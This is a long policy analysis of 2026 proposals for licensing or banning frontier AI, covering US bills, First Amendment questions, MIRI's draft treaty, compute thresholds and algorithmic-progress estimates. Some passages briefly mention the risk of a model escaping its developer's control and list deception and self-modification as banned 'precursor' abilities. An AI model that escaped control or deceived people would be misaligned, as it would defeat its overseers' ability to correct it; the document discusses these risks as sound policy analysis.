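In Executive Order 14409, of June 2, 2026, President Trump asked developers of the most capable models to give the government early access and disclaimed any licensing requirement. The order followed what IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI* calls the president's "recent pivot" toward overseeing such models. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the government's reviews are voluntary "in name only". The center is a liberal think tank and a frequent critic of the president, but its argument rests mostly on a sequence of public events.

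- On June 12, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and the public lost access to them.
- On June 26, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners. It said the government had asked for this and knew who the partners were.
- On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch.
- In early August, the administration reportedly finished its framework for voluntary reviews but didn't publish it.

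*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House body called the SI ("super intelligence") Force has since told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by December 31. It also describes MONITOR's approval requirement as "in effect formalizing" what the administration already does.

Whether this amounts to approval depends on what happens to a company that refuses to cooperate. The three clearest pieces of evidence point to different levels of regulation.

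| Action | What it most resembles | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Export controls on Mythos and Fable | Blocking power | Officials acted against particular models that were already available |
| GPT-5.6's limited release | Approval in practice | OpenAI waited for the government before a broad launch, though the order didn't require it to |
| The SI Force's deadline | Audit | Developers must hire an auditor, but hiring one isn't the same as getting permission to launch |

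GPT-5.6 is the best evidence for Hashim and colleagues' view. OpenAI, which had seen what happened to Anthropic two weeks earlier, delayed the model's broad launch for 12 days. But a company might also agree to a short delay to protect its government contracts or because it thinks the request is reasonable. A better test would be a developer launching against the government's express wishes, which neither company did.

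"Approval in effect" fairly describes what the largest American developers faced in the summer of 2026, although no statute makes an unreviewed release unlawful. The arrangement also lacks most of what makes a license tolerable, such as a published standard, a deadline, written reasons and a right of appeal. The Center for American Progress warns that officials could secretly favor one party's campaign or a company in which the president's family had invested. It still wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions, with disclosure and court review.

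FRONTIER's July text would have made its emergency orders the only way for any federal official to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That might not have prevented a repeat of June, because officials could have given another reason for restricting Anthropic's models, such as keeping them from foreign users.

### MONITOR and the First Amendment

Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, according to a release carried by Targeted News Service. Hashim and colleagues describe it as a "full-on licensing regime", under which a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model. Private verification organizations would evaluate the models. In September, Schiff's *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) had praised the related idea of putting independent monitors inside AI companies.

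The main constitutional objection is that such a system is a prior restraint, a government restriction on speech before it occurs. American courts are more suspicious of prior restraints than of penalties afterward. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that required cinemas to get a censor's approval for each film. It held that a state could review films in advance only if the censor had to decide quickly, go to court to stop a film, and carry the burden of proof, and the court had to rule promptly. If those rules apply to AI models, an approval system with no deadline would almost certainly be unconstitutional.

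It is unclear whether they apply. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a panel of federal appeals judges treated the source code of encryption software as speech and found the export licensing rules for it unconstitutional. The court later withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, so it isn't binding. Developers who want to publish model weights could make a similar argument. The argument would be weaker for a company selling access to a model that can carry out tasks, and weaker still for one that only wants to use the model internally.

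The government would reply that it is regulating what a model can do, such as break into a computer network, not what anyone says. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Supreme Court let a city require permits for large events in its parks without all the *Freedman* safeguards, because the permits didn't depend on the content of anyone's speech. The city still needed clear standards, and applicants had to be able to challenge a refusal in court.

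A license based on tests of dangerous skills has a reasonable chance of surviving a legal challenge on those grounds. A license that officials could refuse for any reason would be much more vulnerable, especially if they used it to influence the political opinions a model expresses. The Center for American Progress fears that officials will use the present system this way. Congress could reduce the legal risk by writing narrow criteria, a short deadline and quick court review into the law. Anthropic's draft would be easier to defend than MONITOR because it requires the government to go to court first, but that requirement would also make it slow to stop a dangerous model.

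### SAFE: government evaluators inside the companies

Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the SAFE AI Act in November and a full discussion draft on December 2. Maloy is a Republican and the other two are Democrats, which makes SAFE the only bipartisan bill of the three that Hashim and colleagues compare. (Obernolte is not formally on the revised FRONTIER Act, though Trahan says they are still talking.)

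SAFE would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies release them or use them internally. Models would have to meet safety standards set by the government, and the Secretary of Commerce could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. A coalition of advocacy groups had asked for similar measures in a September letter to Senate leaders, posted by ARI (2026), which called for binding standards written by the government and mandatory independent audits.

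The draft would also let CAISI limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities, or how much goes into building them, and require a certain level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think these powers would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. Developers would be liable for unintended actions by their models that harm other people.

Whether SAFE amounts to licensing depends on what happens when testing runs late. If a developer may not release a model until government evaluators have finished, slow testing delays the release just as a slow licensing office would. If the developer only has to give evaluators access and can launch unless the Secretary objects, the government can block a release without having to approve it. In the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Jacobs refers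 to "targeted emergency authority" for serious and immediate dangers, which sounds like a power to block releases. Maloy says there that companies should show "they've done their homework" before wide use, which is closer to requiring that testing be finished first.

Hashim and colleagues say SAFE's biggest weakness is that most of it would take effect only after 18 months. If Congress passed it on July 1, 2027, developers wouldn't face most of the rules until January 2029. The power to issue emergency orders would take effect almost immediately, so for the first 18 months SAFE would work much like FRONTIER, but without FRONTIER's verifiers.

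The revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three because it still sets no binding federal safety standards. All three bills would now leave stronger state laws in place, whereas FRONTIER's July version would have overridden much of what California, New York and Illinois had passed.

### The bills side by side

| Proposal | Line | Evaluator | Evidence that matters | Does it cover internal use? |
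|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | 10^26 FLOP | Energy Department | Proof that the developer took part and supplied what officials requested | The duty to take part does; the ban on release doesn't |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | 10^26 FLOP, then revenue and spending | Licensed private verifiers, for very large developers | For an order, an imminent catastrophic risk | Yes |
| Anthropic's draft | Frontier models | Private evaluators that certify themselves | For a block, an imminent risk of mass casualties or $1 billion in damage | Apparently, since the government could block "use" |
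| MONITOR Act | Advanced models | Private verification organizations | Whatever the regulator requires for approval | The approval requirement covers release |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Frontier models | Government staff inside the company | Test results that meet government standards | Yes |

If the approval requirement covers only release, a company waiting for approval could still use its model internally for research, including research on the next model. The most capable systems could then be in use for months where outsiders can't see them. Some of the gravest risks, such as a model escaping its developer's control, don't depend on release.

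### Ninety days without a decision

Suppose the large laboratory from the earlier example finishes a model trained with 3 × 10^26 FLOP on March 1. The laboratory has $8 billion in annual revenue and has spent more than $10 billion on AI development over three years, so it meets both financial tests for FRONTIER's top tier. It has given officials everything they asked for, but by May 30, 90 days later, the government has not decided whether to approve the model.

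| Regime | Can it release the model on May 30? | Who has to prove the case? | How can the developer appeal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Yes, if officials accept that it has taken part | The government, to collect a fine | Through the ordinary courts |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Yes, and it could have done so on March 1 | The Secretary of Commerce | At a fast hearing, then in federal court |
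| Anthropic's draft | Yes, unless a court has blocked the model | The Commerce Department, before any block | In a higher court, presumably |
| MONITOR Act | No, unless the law treats silence as consent | The developer, in practice | Depends on the final text |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Only if unfinished tests don't hold up release | Depends on how the standards work | Depends on the final text |
| The administration's current practice | Lawfully, yes, but officials might retaliate | Nobody, formally | No set procedure |

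Hashim and colleagues don't mention a deadline for decisions under MONITOR or SAFE. For MONITOR, the deadline is the most important detail after the approval requirement. With a 60-day limit and a rule that treats no response as approval, the laboratory could have launched at the end of April. This arrangement would be much like the merger waiting period described earlier.

Consent by silence makes delay less harmful but brings back the problem of a weak or overworked regulator. A dangerous model could get through because nobody had time to test it. One compromise would be to let ordinary models go ahead when the deadline passes but require a written decision for any model that has shown a dangerous skill in testing. That would leave far fewer cases in which silence could do serious harm, either by letting a dangerous model through or by holding up a safe one.

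### What a delay costs, and who pays

Delaying a model's release can cost far more than reviewing it. Suppose public access to the new model would be worth $20 million a day more than access to existing ones, a figure invented for illustration. A 90-day delay would then cost the public $1.8 billion, or 360 times the $5 million review in the earlier example. To justify that cost, the review would have to lower the chance of a $50 billion disaster by 3.6 percentage points. A 30-day delay would require a reduction of 1.2 points. For any useful model, the length of the delay will probably matter more than the cost of the review.

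Not all of the 90 days would be extra, though, because developers already test their models before release and officials could begin work during training. SAFE's evaluators would already be inside the company. If they shortened the additional wait to a week, the cost in this example would fall to $140 million. That saving is a strong argument for early access, whether or not the law also requires approval.

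The objection that licensing protects established companies applies more to the wait for approval than to the cost of applying. At the prices used earlier, training a model with 10^26 FLOP costs about $112 million in computing, so a $5 million application would add less than 5%. Few companies able to train such a model would give up because of that. But during a 90-day wait, a startup with one product and costs of $1 million a day would spend $90 million before its first sale, while an established rival could keep selling its older models and use the new one internally.

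The objection that approval favors incumbents is strong if approval is slow and fairly weak if it is quick. FRONTIER's tiers help by putting the heaviest duties on the companies with the most money. An approval system could also help by reviewing first-time applicants before the largest developers, or by covering internal use so that waiting holds back every developer. Neither change would stop large companies from lobbying over the standards, and they will have more staff to do it.

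The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and any bill it hasn't passed will lapse. Schiff will then have to reintroduce his bill, which will be one month old.

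## How would a ban on superintelligence use thresholds?

Under an approval system, a developer can release even the most powerful model if the regulator is satisfied. Supporters of a ban on superintelligence use the term to mean, roughly, AI that is far better than people at every kind of mental work. They think nobody yet knows how to show that such a model is safe, so no regulator should be able to approve one. A ban has to stop developers before they build superintelligence, so its threshold also has to cover models well short of it.

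The most detailed proposals set two thresholds. Below the lower one, developers can train whatever they like. Between the two, they need approval or have to accept monitoring. Above the upper one, training is illegal. The middle range allows developers to build useful models. Officials can also learn from it what models of a given size can do, which gives them some warning if the ban starts too high.

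### MIRI's draft treaty

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a full treaty with this design in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned that superintelligence could cause human extinction. The United States and China would lead the coalition that enforces the treaty, and the halt could last for decades. The table lists the treaty's computing limits and the cost of that much computing at the prices used earlier.

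| Training run | Treatment | Cost of computing at the line |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | Free, with no report | $11,000 |
| From 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Report in advance, get written approval and accept monitoring | $11,000 to $1.1 million |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned, unless the treaty's technical body makes an exception | $1.1 million |
| More than 10^23 FLOP of further training on a model older than the treaty | Banned | $110,000 |

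The middle band is a strict licensing system. The developer's government must give the technical body all the training code, supervised access to all the training data, and an estimate of the FLOP. An American and a Chinese inspector must both be at the site and approve the run in writing. The developer can use only training methods on an approved list. A Polish university that wanted to spend $20,000 on computing would therefore need permission from two foreign governments, and the article on training sets no deadline for their answer.

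Developers had already exceeded the upper threshold when MIRI published the draft, for example with DeepSeek-V3. Scher and colleagues cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which also set limits below existing levels and forced the naval powers to scrap dozens of large warships. But MIRI's draft would let companies keep running their existing models, partly because many are available for download and no treaty could recall them.

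The separate limit on post-training is meant to stop developers from greatly improving those older models. It would block heavy reinforcement learning but not every improvement that takes little compute. On the earlier figures, DeepSeek-V3's post-training took only about 6 × 10^21 FLOP. A developer could repeat that on an old model without telling anyone, because it falls below even the lower threshold. MIRI's draft would also slow the discovery of new improvements by banning research into much better training methods, but developers already know many existing ones.

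### Sixteen chips for a week

A limit on training is hard to enforce if people can train in secret. The draft therefore requires owners of more than 16 H100-equivalents in one connected group to keep them at monitored sites. In 2025, 16 H100s cost about $500,000, so the rule would affect very few hobbyists. Owners would still own their chips and could use them to run existing models. *How to Catch a GPU* compares eight proposals, and only this one would gather chips into monitored facilities.

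Scher and colleagues say that 16 H100s would take 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP. If the chips average half their top speed on 16-bit numbers:

10^22 ÷ (16 × 989 × 10^12 × 0.5) ≈ 1.26 million seconds, or about 15 days

This is twice MIRI's figure because Scher and colleagues assume that the developer trains with 8-bit numbers, which an H100 processes about twice as fast as 16-bit numbers. The draft counts an 8-bit operation as a full FLOP, so "about a week" is correct under its rules for a developer who trains this way. Training with 16-bit numbers takes about two weeks.

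| Limit | With 8-bit numbers | With 16-bit numbers |
|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP, where approval begins | 7 days | 15 days |
| 10^23 FLOP, the ban on post-training | 10 weeks | 5 months |
| 10^24 FLOP, the general ban | 2 years | 4 years |

The chip limit protects the general ban fairly well, since few people would run a secret project for two years to train a model weaker than ones they could download. It protects the post-training limit much less well, because someone with 16 unmonitored chips and a powerful downloaded model could exceed that limit in a few months. Scher and colleagues call their numbers best guesses and say the chip limit might have to fall to eight, which would double both times.

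### Three plans with higher lines

The other proposals with FLOP limits start their bans higher. The table shows the limits as *How to Catch a GPU* lists them.

| Proposal | Approval or monitoring from | Ban from | Limits on computing speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft | 10^22 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP | Monitoring above 16 H100-equivalents |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues' "pause button" | None listed | 10^25 FLOP | None listed |
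| *A Narrow Path* | 10^25 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP | License above 10^17 FLOP/s, ban above 10^19 |
| Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* | 10^25 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP | Extra controls above 10^18 FLOP/s, ban above 10^20 |

*A Narrow Path* is a 2025 plan by Andrea Miotti and colleagues. If its speed limit applies to the clusters that train models, that limit may restrict training more than the plan's upper limit of 10^27 FLOP does. At half speed, a cluster capable of 10^19 FLOP/s, or about 10,000 H100s, would perform only about 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP in a year and would need more than six years to reach 10^27.

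ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, a brief from a campaign group, describes how the middle band might work in the United States. It proposes three licenses:

- a training license for any model above 10^25 FLOP, which requires a detailed plan for managing risks and shutting the model down;
- a compute license for cloud companies and data centers above 10^17 FLOP/s, or about 100 H100s, which would have to track their hardware and identify their customers;
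- an application license for anyone who builds a product on a licensed model, who would have to declare its purpose.

One hospital chatbot could therefore depend on three companies, each with a different license. The brief proposes automatically approving applications for the third license if they closely resemble earlier ones and add no significant capabilities.

ControlAI's brief bans certain abilities in models of any size and sets no upper FLOP limit. AI must not surpass people at general tasks, improve other AI systems or escape its assigned environment. Developers must also be able to make a strong case that a system's dangerous capabilities stay within limits. A small model with one of the banned abilities would be illegal even though its developer needed no training license. As with any capability test, though, a developer may not know it has broken the rule until the model is finished.

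*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) argues that the main danger comes from systems that are at once highly autonomous, general and intelligent. Its *Appendixes* propose that developers register training runs above 10^25 FLOP. Chips in a cluster above 10^18 FLOP/s, or about 1,000 H100s, would need regular permission from a remote control system to keep working. This permission amounts to a license that can expire at any time, whereas registration is only notification.

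Aguirre's 10^20 FLOP/s limit applies to running a model, not training it. Aguirre defines the rate by the computing used to produce each successive output, so a service shouldn't reach the limit just because many people use it. But in the appendix, Aguirre also suggests using the cluster's total speed as an approximation, which would include the computing done for all users.

Aguirre also counts training compute more broadly than MIRI's draft appears to. If a large model produces the training data for a smaller one, the smaller model's total includes the compute used to train the large model. A developer therefore couldn't stay under 10^27 FLOP by training a large model and selling only a smaller one trained on its output. The large model would itself be illegal unless someone had trained it before the ban or in a country outside it.

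### Why the upper lines differ a thousandfold

The proposed bans start at thresholds ranging from MIRI's 10^24 FLOP, which costs about $1.1 million in computing, to Aguirre's 10^27 FLOP, which costs about $1.1 billion. A startup could afford to exceed the lower limit, but only a few very large companies could reach the higher one.

MIRI's limit is low because Scher and colleagues think danger may be close and nobody can say how close. They chose a level at which they expected models to be harmless with 2025 methods, then left room for those methods to improve. They also want to stop before AI can automate AI research. After that point, a government would have to control what models do as well as how developers train them, which is much harder. They therefore reject waiting for clearer signs of danger.

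Aguirre is more willing to accept general-purpose models like the existing ones, provided they lack at least one of the three dangerous properties. A ban at 10^27 FLOP would still allow training runs up to ten times the size of those that first passed 10^26 in 2025.

The proposals also differ in how much policing they need. A secret project with 16 H100 chips would take two years to reach the limit in MIRI's ban. Reaching a limit of 10^27 FLOP in two years would require 16,000 H100s, a group large enough for satellites to find. MIRI chose its limit even though it is much harder to enforce, and Scher and colleagues admit that finding groups of fewer than 100 chips may be "quite difficult".

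If superintelligence is as dangerous as MIRI believes, it is probably right that setting the threshold too high would be worse than setting it too low. But part of its draft treaty is out of date. The draft lets companies keep running existing models because, as of August 2025, those models didn't obviously seem able to speed up the creation of superintelligence. The 2026 break-in at Hugging Face was far from a catastrophe, but it suggests that a treaty signed now would need more provisions on how people use existing models.

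### A protein model and a chatbot

All these proposals exempt some systems because they are small, and several also exempt systems because of what they do. To compare the two kinds of exemption, suppose two developers each plan a training run of 2 × 10^24 FLOP, one for a model that predicts the shapes of proteins and the other for a general chatbot. This is probably large for a protein model, but using the same size for both shows what difference the type of system makes.

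| Proposal | Protein model | General chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft | Banned, unless the technical body makes an exception | Banned, with little prospect of an exception |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | Below the ban | Below the ban |
| ControlAI's brief | No training license, but must lack the forbidden abilities | No training license, but must lack the forbidden abilities |
| Aguirre's risk tiers | No duties in training; perhaps an approved safety case before release | The same if it is like GPT-4; registration and an approved safety case if it matches human experts |

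MIRI's draft lets the technical body make exceptions for activities such as safety testing, self-driving cars and medical technology. The body can allow a supervised training run to exceed 10^24 FLOP, or presume approval for a smaller one. The protein model would have a good chance of an exception, although the US or China could veto it. The chatbot would be very unlikely to get one, because the treaty is meant to stop the development of general ability.

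Aguirre's tiers depend on how many of the three dangerous properties a system has. AlphaFold, a protein model, counts as highly intelligent but not general. GPT-4 counts as general but not highly intelligent or autonomous. These dissimilar models therefore belong in the same tier. A chatbot that matches human experts across many subjects has two of the properties and belongs one tier higher. If it can also carry out long tasks without supervision, it has all three, and the government must approve its safety plan before training. The ban covers "any model" above 10^27 FLOP, so apparently even a protein model that large would be illegal.

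A lawmaker has to decide whether a system must be small, harmless in type, or both to be allowed. Under MIRI's draft, either can be enough, because any training run below 10^22 FLOP is exempt whatever its purpose, and a larger one can get an exception based on its purpose. ControlAI in effect requires both, since even a small model can't have a forbidden ability. This closes more gaps but gives small developers less certainty, because they can't rely on a FLOP count alone.

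Under Aguirre's liability rules, a developer of an advanced system would normally have to pay for any harm the system caused, even if the developer had been careful. A "safe harbor" would restore the ordinary rule, under which the developer usually pays only if it was at fault. Developers could claim one if a system was weak, narrow or passive (able to do little without direct human involvement). They could also claim one if they showed that the system was safe, or if it used at most a tenth of the compute limits.

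At 2 × 10^24 FLOP, both models qualify automatically because of their size, and the developers need only supply credible estimates of their computing. At 5 × 10^26 FLOP, neither model is small enough to qualify. The developer of the protein model could still argue that it was narrow, but an agency or an auditor credentialed by one would have to approve the argument. The chatbot's developer would have to show that it was weak or passive, which would be difficult for a model that large. An exemption based on a model's type therefore requires something close to a license.

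Exempting narrow models makes more sense if the goal is to prevent loss of control than if it is to prevent misuse. A protein model is unlikely to escape human control, but someone might use it to help design a weapon. MIRI's draft explicitly encourages research on drug discovery, and ControlAI's list of forbidden abilities doesn't mention biology, though its rule about dangerous capabilities could cover it. A government adopting either plan would still need separate rules for dangerous biological tools.

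### The Sanders–Casar bill

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled on September 23, 2026, would put a similar design into American law. It would combine a permanent ban, a temporary pause and an approval system, and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence to run them.

The ban's threshold would be based on an AI's abilities, not on compute. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary Sanders and Casar published before introducing the bill, defines superintelligence in two ways. The first is AI that matches or exceeds human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that could easily be modified to do so. The second is AI that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the US government.

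The first definition is much broader than MIRI's, which covers only AI capable of destroying humanity. Many people would call a system that only matches human performance artificial general intelligence, the stage before superintelligence. A court could find that the best models of 2026 already match people at a broad range of tasks. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) describes the bill as covering AI that "exceeds" human ability, which would leave developers a little more room. Whether the law bans only future systems or also some that companies already sell could therefore depend on this difference in wording.

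The bill also bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). These include the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive people, or to modify their own functions. The weapons criterion is a plausible test of danger, but the deception criterion could cover almost any capable chatbot, since one that can write a convincing story can probably write a convincing lie. The department would need to explain how much deception, and in what circumstances, makes a model illegal.

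The pause would cover "advanced" AI and last until the new department is operating and has issued safety rules. After that, developers would have to submit plans before starting development and get final approval before releasing a model to the public. The bill is therefore a licensing proposal, like the MONITOR Act, as well as a ban.

*Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that developers would need permits to work on advanced AI and would have to give the department's secretary complete access to their digital and physical infrastructure. The secretary would decide what counts as "advanced" and could adjust the threshold as the technology changed.

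| Band | What falls in it | During the pause | After the department issues its rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | AI that is not "advanced" | Free of the pause | No permit |
| Middle | "Advanced" AI | Development stops | A permit and approval before release |
| Highest | Superintelligence and systems with the "precursor" characteristics | Banned | Banned |

The protein model would probably fall in the lowest band if the secretary based the line on general ability, and in the middle band if the secretary used a low compute threshold. It might be illegal if it could help design a biological weapon. The chatbot's band would depend on where the secretary drew the line and how well the chatbot compared with people.

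The pause has no fixed end, so any delay in setting up the department would extend it for every advanced project, not just one applicant's. A president who disliked the department could leave it understaffed, which would prolong the pause. The pause also has to begin before there is a secretary to define "advanced". Congress could solve this problem by writing a temporary compute threshold into the bill.

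People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years. Sanders and Casar compare this with existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies could face a "corporate death penalty", which normally means the government dissolves them. Such penalties are understandable for someone who knowingly builds a system that could overthrow the government, but harder to justify for a developer that mistakenly thought its chatbot was slightly worse than people at a broad range of tasks.

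Some employees of leading AI companies, including a safety researcher at OpenAI, support the bill. Cappelletti thought it unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. Democrats will control both houses from January, but Wilkins says it is unclear whether the party's more moderate members will support it.

### The cost of stopping

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF, 2026), a think tank that favors innovation, called the proposed ban "a profound mistake". Its president, Daniel Castro, argued that better AI could speed up medical and scientific research, raise productivity and lower costs for families.

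Supporters of a ban reply that most of these benefits don't require superintelligence. Casar told reporters that the bill wouldn't pause all AI and that he was excited about AI's potential for "medical breakthroughs". Aguirre wants companies to build "Tool AI", which can be very capable but lacks the full combination of autonomy, generality and intelligence. He thinks such tools could transform medicine, science and education while people stayed in control.

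This reply works well for a protein model. It is less convincing for research that draws on many fields or takes many steps, where a general and fairly autonomous system might be much more useful than a set of narrow tools. Scher and colleagues at MIRI acknowledge that their treaty would give up some beneficial abilities, impose costs on industry and financial markets, and end the American lead in AI, but they think a race to superintelligence is worse.

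Suppose a halt costs the world $1 trillion a year in lost benefits and lasts 20 years, for a total of $20 trillion. Suppose also that we value human extinction only as the loss of ten years of world economic output, which is $1,000 trillion at Aguirre's figure of $100 trillion a year. The halt is then worthwhile if it lowers the chance of extinction by at least 2 percentage points. These figures are very rough, but the true break-even point should be lower because the extinction figure leaves out nearly everything that makes extinction bad.

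Scher and colleagues say many experts put the chance that AI causes human extinction at around 10%. Someone who accepts that figure and thinks a halt would remove most of the risk should support a halt even if it required very large sacrifices. ITIF could reasonably answer that the risk is far smaller, or that a halt would only postpone it. MIRI's case therefore depends on researchers using the extra time to learn how to make superintelligence safe, and on governments keeping the halt in place until the researchers succeed.

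A halt in one country would achieve much less. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the technology industry, oppose a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. MIRI's own estimate supports their position, since Scher and colleagues think if the United States stopped alone, it might gain only about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up.

The Sanders–Casar bill would direct the new department to work with the State Department on international agreements, but the domestic pause would take effect without them. That may be defensible as a way to show other countries that the US is serious. It is also a large sacrifice to make before any agreement exists, particularly when President Trump has told the United Nations that he opposes a "globalist scheme to control" AI.

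### Who would hold the power?

A ban strong enough to work would give governments a great deal of power. MIRI's draft would let them track chips, inspect training code and restrict research. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers who had worked on restricted topics, and the technical body could monitor where those researchers work. Scher and colleagues estimate that leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, few enough to keep track of. They accept that restricting research is "normally a bad idea", but argue that a limit on computing alone would fail once better methods let developers achieve more with less computing.

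They also accept that an authoritarian government could abuse these powers, but argue that continuing the race would be more dangerous because one to ten people might control an obedient superintelligence. To limit abuse, they propose keeping officials' powers narrow, publishing more about how officials use them, and having several countries share control. They note that governments already inspect nuclear plants and keep some nuclear research secret.

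This is a fair reply to someone who expects superintelligence soon, but someone who doesn't will see it as accepting new surveillance now for protection against a danger that may never arrive. The comparison with nuclear plants also has limits. Nuclear inspectors visit a few hundred sites that are hard to hide, while MIRI's rule covers anyone with more than about two servers full of advanced chips. Shared control would at first mean control by two governments, each able to veto what everyone else could train.

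The American proposals divide power differently. The Sanders–Casar bill would let one secretary, who would normally answer to the president, define "advanced" AI and inspect every company that develops it. ControlAI would give the job to a commission with staggered terms and no more than a bare majority from either party. A commission is harder for one president to control. It would probably also decide more slowly, but that is less of a drawback than usual for a body whose main task is to stop things.

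A ban on training could also concentrate economic power. Scher and colleagues estimate that by mid-2025 developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models above 10^24 FLOP. Under their proposed treaty, the owners could keep selling access to those models, while nobody else could legally train a rival. Open-weight models would provide some competition, since any company could run them. But a company with a much better closed model could keep its lead for as long as the halt lasted, and it would have a strong incentive to lobby against changing the upper threshold.

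## How should a threshold change over time?

A threshold in FLOP goes out of date in two opposite ways. Developers train larger models every year, so more models cross a fixed threshold, which is a reason to raise it. Researchers also keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute, so models below the threshold become as capable as those that used to be above it, which is a reason to lower it.

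Whether the threshold should rise or fall depends on its purpose. A government that wants to watch only the few most advanced models should raise the threshold as those models advance. If it wants to stop anyone from building a model that can help make a pandemic virus, it should lower the threshold, because such a model is no safer once better ones exist, unless the better ones have also given defenders a way to cope.

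### How quickly the compute requirement falls

Suppose the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of r each year. The time it takes to fall tenfold is:

years = log 10 ÷ log r

At threefold a year, what takes 10^26 FLOP today will take 10^25 after about 2.1 years.

The usual estimate is threefold a year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gathers estimates from about 2.5-fold to 3.2-fold, but the data behind them are old or indirect. One estimate covers language models from 2012 to 2023 and another image classification. The highest of these comes from *The Price of Progress* (2025), which infers it from the falling price of running open models, not from the cost of training them. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) also uses threefold but notes a more recent estimate of about sixfold.

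Anson Ho reached a higher estimate by trying to include post-training. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, published in February 2026, Ho put the rate at about tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that it is between twofold and 50-fold.

| Yearly fall in required compute | Basis | Time from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | Bottom of Ho's range | 3.3 years |
| 3-fold | The usual figure | 2.1 years |
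| 10-fold | Ho's best guess | 1 year |
| 50-fold | Top of Ho's range | 7 months |

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* goes slightly beyond the table. It tracks how the least compute used to reach each level of a test index fell over time. This is close to what a regulator would want to know, but the 60-fold figure depends on subjective weights for the different levels.

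Ho calls the evidence "pretty shoddy". Developers often don't disclose their training compute, and most tests become too easy for models within a few years. Models may also do better on tests than on real work. One critic argued that a paper Ho co-wrote could have overstated the rate by up to ninefold.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 88% of the algorithmic progress it measures (on a logarithmic scale) to two changes, both of which help large models more than small ones. Developers moved from an older network design, the LSTM, to the transformer, and they learned to balance a model's size against the amount of training data. According to Ho, the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16.

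If that pattern holds for much larger models, the headline figures overstate how much a developer limited to 10^24 FLOP gains each year, and a threshold cut to a third of its level every year would soon cover harmless models. But the experiments used at most 10^18 FLOP, and the results for modern models extrapolate the trend by five orders of magnitude.

Better training data could help small developers more. They can train a model on the output of a stronger one, a technique called distillation. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of a larger model's performance with 3% of its training compute. So the capability a model below the threshold can reach depends partly on what developers above the threshold release.

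### How many models will cross the line?

Training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026. At that rate, the largest training runs grow tenfold in about 17 months.

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many models will pass fixed thresholds by 2028. They first projected the total computing power available for AI, with median growth of 4.1-fold a year. That rate averages a detailed forecast of 3.4-fold and a historical rate of 6.3-fold, with three times as much weight on the forecast. They assumed that 40% of the total would go to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% after that.

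They then divided the training compute among models of different sizes. The largest model of each year got between 5% and 50%. They divided the rest using a historical pattern in which models within a factor of ten of the largest receive about 90% of all training compute. They ran the forecast 1,000 times with different values for the uncertain quantities.

| By the end of | Models above 10^25 FLOP: median (90% range) | Models above 10^26 FLOP: median (90% range) |
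|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) |

Kumar and Manning also tested a relative threshold, which covers any model trained with at least a tenth as much compute as the largest one so far. The number of models covered would barely grow from 2025 to 2028, with a median of 14–16 a year.

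The contrast is smaller than it looks because the table counts all models to date, while the relative figure counts only each year's new ones. Based on the medians, roughly 32 new models would cross 10^25 FLOP in 2026 and 48 in 2028. The number crossing 10^26 would double from about 17 to 34. A licensing office with a fixed threshold would need to keep hiring, but its workload wouldn't grow tenfold.

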